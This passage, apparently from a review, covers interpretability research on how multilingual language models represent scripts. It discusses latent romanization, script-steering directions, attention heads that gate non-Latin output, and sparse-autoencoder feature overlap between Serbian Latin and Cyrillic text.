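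In *The Latin Substrate*, Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the same effect in transliteration, converting a word to another script without translating it. They had Llama-2-13B write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. In layers 20 to 40, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanized form "kaduva". Neither the source word nor the answer is in Latin script, so the model must have produced these pieces itself.

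To measure how often this happens, both groups checked every step at which the model wrote a token. For word $i$, step $t$ and layer $\ell$, let $r$ be 1 if the lens gives some piece of the romanized word a probability above 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The latent fraction averages $r$ over the $T_i$ steps of each word and then over all $N$ words:

$$\mathrm{LF}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{\ell,t}^{(i)}.$$

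If the model needs four tokens to write a word and a romanized piece appears at one of them, that word scores 0.25.

Saji and colleagues found latent romanization in six of the seven languages they measured. The exception was Chinese, whose characters mostly don't spell out sounds. In most languages the romanized fraction was at most 0.01 for the first token of a word and at most 0.2 for the last. It was higher when the model repeated a word than when it translated one, and Gurgurov and colleagues found still higher values for transliteration. Romanized pieces are therefore most common in tasks that depend on a word's form rather than its meaning.

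The very low values at the first token make it unlikely that romanization is a necessary step. The model has to settle on a word before it writes the first piece, so a Latin form should be visible there if the model always used one. Saji and colleagues suggest that the first token requires a harder decision, which leaves fewer layers where the romanized form can appear. One could test whether the model uses the Latin pieces at all by deleting the direction for "adu" a few layers before the output and checking whether the model can still write the Devanagari. Until someone does this, *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, seems right to call the observation "nascent".

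### A direction for script

Gurgurov and colleagues next tested how clearly the hidden states separate two scripts. They took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its usual script and in Latin letters, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of linear probes trained to identify the script was near chance in early layers and almost perfect in later ones. The cosine similarity between the two versions of a sentence fell with depth.

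The poor early accuracy is surprising because the two versions consist of different tokens at the input, so even a simple probe should be able to tell them apart. The researchers also tested two Aya models, where the probes did well in most layers, and they attribute this to overfitting. But the script could simply be easy to detect in every layer, and the Llama probes may have failed early for a technical reason, such as the scale of the hidden states. The falling similarity is better evidence that the two scripts diverge towards the output.

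The same averages gave the researchers a way to change the script. At each layer they computed

$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{native}}}{\|\bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{native}}\|},$$

where the two terms in the numerator are the average hidden states for romanized and native-script sentences. Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ in every layer pushes the reply towards Latin letters, and subtracting it pushes the reply towards the native script. For example, someone asks in Devanagari how to manage time better, and the steered model gives its tips in romanized Hindi. Moderate steering usually worked in both directions, but switching to the native script took less force and was more reliable. The success rate counts only the script, so a reply in English would also have passed as a switch to Latin.

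A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also turned Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and other scripts into Latin letters. The opposite direction led to various scripts, with Polish sometimes drifting towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The direction therefore seems to separate Latin from non-Latin writing, and something else in the model determines which non-Latin script comes out.

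Speech recognition models have a similar direction, which *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) found in every layer of the part that writes the transcript. Adding this direction could make a model write spoken Italian in Cyrillic letters, and the spellings tended to follow the pronunciation.

### Five attention heads

Steering every layer does not show where the model chooses the script. To find out, Gurgurov and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, using 50 pairs of prompts with the same content in two scripts. They copied the head's output at the last token of one prompt into the run on the other and measured the change in

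$$m = \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{native}}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log\sum_{t\in V_{\text{Latin}}} e^{z_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$. One set contains the tokens that begin with native-script letters, and the other contains those that begin with Latin letters. The difference $m$ is the log of the odds that the next token is in the native script, so raising $m$ by 2 multiplies those odds by about 7.

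When the researchers copied activations from Devanagari runs into Latin runs, a few heads in layers 20 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had large effects, of about 2, while most heads had almost none. In the other direction, no head stood out, and the effects were about 0.3, which changes the odds by a third.

They then patched the five strongest heads while the model wrote 60-token replies to 70 new prompts. The table shows how often the replies changed script.

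| Change of script | Patched at the first token only | Patched at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Patching five random heads never changed the script, and neither did patching the five lowest-ranked ones. Patching only the top two or three heads almost never changed it either, so the top five depend on one another. The gap between the two columns suggests that these heads influence the script throughout the reply, not just at the start.

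Gurgurov and colleagues call this group of heads a gate for non-Latin output, but other components can usually keep the output in Devanagari without the strongest heads. When the researchers set the ten strongest to zero on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of the replies switched to Latin letters.

The strongest heads for Hindi and Arabic were largely the same. In most of five other languages, including Russian and Greek, patching these heads with activations from prompts in that language also changed the script. The effects were sometimes weaker in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because larger models use more than ten heads for this task.

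### Why the two directions differ

The researchers explain the asymmetry by treating Latin script as the model's default. Copying activations from a Devanagari run adds a strong signal for Devanagari. Copying them from a Latin run removes that signal but adds little for Latin, so the model switches to Latin only if its default takes over. The zeroing experiment fits this account, since switching off the heads turned some Devanagari replies into Latin ones but never the reverse.

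Their selection of heads exaggerates the difference. They ranked the heads by the sum of their effects in both directions, and the effects towards Devanagari dominated the ranking because they were several times larger. The experiment therefore used the best heads for producing Devanagari even when testing the switch to Latin. The gap narrowed with ten heads. Choosing a separate set of heads for the switch to Latin would be fairer, but it probably wouldn't eliminate the gap, because no single head had a large effect in that direction.

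### Reading is a separate question

All of these experiments measure the script of the output. The lens covers only the last ten layers, and the patches replace activations just before the model generates output. A model could pass all of these tests and still represent फूल and "phool" completely differently when they appear in the input.

Saji and colleagues tested reading more directly, using Gemma-2-9B and prompts for translating a word into Italian. They copied the hidden state at the end of a Hindi word into a prompt about a different word, replacing that prompt's state at a chosen layer and all later ones. If the copied state comes from the Hindi word for "elephant" and the model then writes the Italian for "elephant", the state carried the word's meaning. They ran the test with Hindi words in Devanagari and with the same words in Latin letters.

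The script made almost no difference to the probability of the copied concept at each layer. The KL divergence between the two scripts' curves was below 0.01, where zero would mean no difference. Averaging the states from five Indian languages gave the same result. The model had to answer in Italian both times, so the choice between Devanagari and Latin output couldn't affect the comparison.

This is good evidence that the model extracts the same usable meaning from both spellings of simple words. It doesn't show that the hidden states are alike, because later layers could derive the same Italian word from two different states. The curves are also averages over 200 samples, which could hide individual words whose meaning the model extracts from only one script.

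*The Latin Substrate* describes asking an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, in Marathi, to tell a short story. When the request was in Devanagari, the model began a story about a little bird. When the same request was in Latin letters, "Mala ek chhoti gosht sanga", it replied about something that takes five or six ingredients. The model probably confused the Marathi word for "story" with the Hindi word for "meat". The two are spelled differently in Devanagari, but both become "gosht" in Latin letters, so the model would have had to tell them apart from context.

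One prompt, in Greek written with Latin letters, asked about the best Greek food and used "fagito" for "food". The patched heads made the model answer in the Greek alphabet, but it wrote φαγίτο instead of the correct φαγητό. Several Greek letters correspond to the Latin "i", and the model used the wrong one, so it seems to have converted the letters one by one instead of retrieving the Greek word. If so, changing the script of the output doesn't require a shared representation of the word.

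### Two opposite results

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a sum of a few features, offer a way to compare what the model represents in each script without waiting for its answer. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active for two texts, their overlap is the Jaccard similarity

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two texts that activate 20 features each and share 15 of them have 25 different features in total, so $J$ is 15/25, or 0.6.

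*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters, using five Gemma 3 models. The features for the same sentence in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. When a sentence was reworded in the same script, the overlap was 0.54, so changing the script altered the features no more than changing the words did.

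The overlap also depended on model size. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, it was only slightly higher for the same sentence (0.50) than for unrelated ones (0.42). In the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.65 for the same sentence and 0.21 for unrelated ones.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They romanized text in nine languages with software and looked for the units (neurons or sparse features) associated with each language. The units for native and romanized text had an overlap of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect, leaving an overlap of about 0.60. Romanized text also shared almost no units with English, so the models weren't simply treating it as English.

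| | Verma and colleagues | *One Language, Two Scripts* |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Nine, romanized by software | Serbian, in two scripts in daily use |
| Models | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, about 1 to 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 0.27 to 27 billion parameters |
| Place in the model | Feed-forward layers, all tokens | Hidden state at the last token |
| Units counted | Those selective for certain languages | All active features |
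| Overlap between scripts | 0.11 to 0.25 in the Llama models | 0.50 to 0.65 |

### Which units each study counts

The row on units accounts for much of the disagreement. Verma and colleagues calculated how often each unit is active in each language, rescaled these rates so that they add up to 1, and took the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A unit's entropy is zero if it is active in only one language and log 10, or about 2.3, if it is equally active in ten. The researchers kept the units with the lowest entropy. For sparse features, they adapted a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) and also required each feature to be active in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language.

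A feature for airports would fail both tests because it should respond to airports in many languages, and far fewer than 98% of sentences mention one. The features that pass respond to nearly any text in, say, Hindi, and the script is an easy way to recognize such text. Even a model that represented meaning identically in both scripts could have separate features for "this is Devanagari" and "this is romanized Hindi". Low overlap among these features is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents meaning differently in the two scripts.

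Karne counted every active feature, which could inflate the overlap because features for punctuation or the end of a sentence would be active in both scripts. But those features would also be active for unrelated sentences, so they can't explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28.

The word-swapping experiment by Saji and colleagues supports this reading. It used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, and Verma and colleagues found little overlap in a model of the same name and size. Both results can hold for one model if switching scripts changes which units mark the language but leaves the meaning of the words available.

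Verma and colleagues' own data also show signs of shared structure. The neurons they selected in both scripts were the best predictors of a language's family, grammar and sounds. Neurons selected only in the native script seem to matter more for generating text. When the researchers set these neurons to their average values for English while Llama-3.2-1B was writing Hindi, the model often switched to fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons selected in both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%. The researchers nevertheless call script-independent neurons necessary for generation in the paper's main text, but unimportant in its appendix. The small effect supports neither claim, because a neuron that behaves similarly in Hindi and English would hardly change when set to its English average.

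### Unfamiliar spelling

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) proposes another explanation for the disagreement. Models rarely encounter text romanized by software, so romanizing a sentence makes it less natural as well as changing its script. By contrast, people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script.

Verma and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity can't be the cause, because the larger models can translate romanized text into English. They scored each translation by its similarity to a reference translation. For Russian, Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 from Cyrillic and 0.67 from Latin letters, which supports their argument. But romanization lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. A model that can barely translate romanized Japanese may activate different units because it doesn't understand the text.

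Unfamiliar spelling and the choice of units could both contribute to the low overlap. Researchers could separate the two by applying both ways of counting to the same texts. If the overlap for romanized Hindi is high when all active features are counted, the choice of units was the main cause. If it stays low for romanized Hindi but is high for Serbian, unfamiliar spelling matters more.

Karne's label study used 300 Serbian sentences and again counted all active features. In Gemma-3-27B, switching between Latin and Cyrillic changed the active features less than rewording or changing the language did. Averaged over all layers, the overlap was 0.73 after switching scripts, 0.63 after rewording an English sentence, and 0.50 after replacing Serbian with Russian. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it still had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

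The 0.73 overlap is higher than the 0.65 Karne reported for the same model, probably because the later study used a smaller dictionary, with 16,384 features instead of 65,536. When Karne tried a much larger dictionary, the overlaps fell but their order stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of autoencoders, the overlap between scripts was only 0.48. These figures depend on both the model and its autoencoder, so comparing the 0.73 directly with the 0.11 from Verma and colleagues would be meaningless.

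The studies agree more on how overlap varies across layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the overlap between the Serbian scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output. Verma and colleagues found that raw neurons overlapped most in the middle layers, though the overlap was still low. Both patterns fit the late heads and the falling similarity that Gurgurov and colleagues observed. Near the output, the model has to prepare the next token in a particular script.

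### Whether a label holds in the other script

A dictionary has far too many features for people to inspect them all, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most and write a short label for it, such as "musical instruments". Someone who monitors a model with these labels assumes that each feature responds to its labeled topic in any script.

Karne tested this with features that had a label describing content and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. Karne measured how often these features, which already worked across two languages and two alphabets, stayed inactive on the same sentence in Serbian. The table gives these miss rates for four of the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B.

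| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic / Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The English and Russian rates are low partly because Karne selected features that were active on other wordings of the same sentences in those languages. The two Serbian columns are a fairer comparison, since Karne didn't use either version to select features. The Serbian rates don't differ reliably at layer 16, but by layer 53 the features fail to activate on Cyrillic about a third more often than on Latin. About two thirds of them are still active on the Cyrillic sentence, compared with about 5% on unrelated sentences.

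All of these features responded to Russian, so they can't be failing because of Cyrillic in general. The problem is specific to Serbian in Cyrillic, which is probably the rarest of the four forms in the training data. Karne cites estimates that Russian makes up 6% to 7% of web pages and Serbian less than 0.3%, and that about 70% of Serbian is in Latin letters. A form's frequency may therefore matter even when both scripts are in everyday use, which gives some support to the explanation based on unfamiliar spelling.

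Tokenization is a competing explanation. The Cyrillic sentences needed 2.26 tokens per word and the Latin ones 1.98. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences. But that calculation averaged the overlap of all features over all layers, and the extra misses are concentrated in the late layers. Repeating it with the misses at layer 53 would be a better test.

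Some misses also reflect the limits of the label more than the effect of the script. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, but the labeled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" responded to a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English and Russian, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The label described only part of what activates the feature, so this miss isn't clearly a failure to detect its topic. Checking an equal number of successful cases would show whether such mismatches are more common among the misses.

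A feature counts as active only if its response exceeds a threshold, so a miss may be a response that fell below it. At layer 31, 11.6% of the active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so a slightly weaker response would have switched them off. Comparing responses in both scripts before the threshold is applied would show whether the model represents a concept more weakly in Cyrillic or fails to recognize it.
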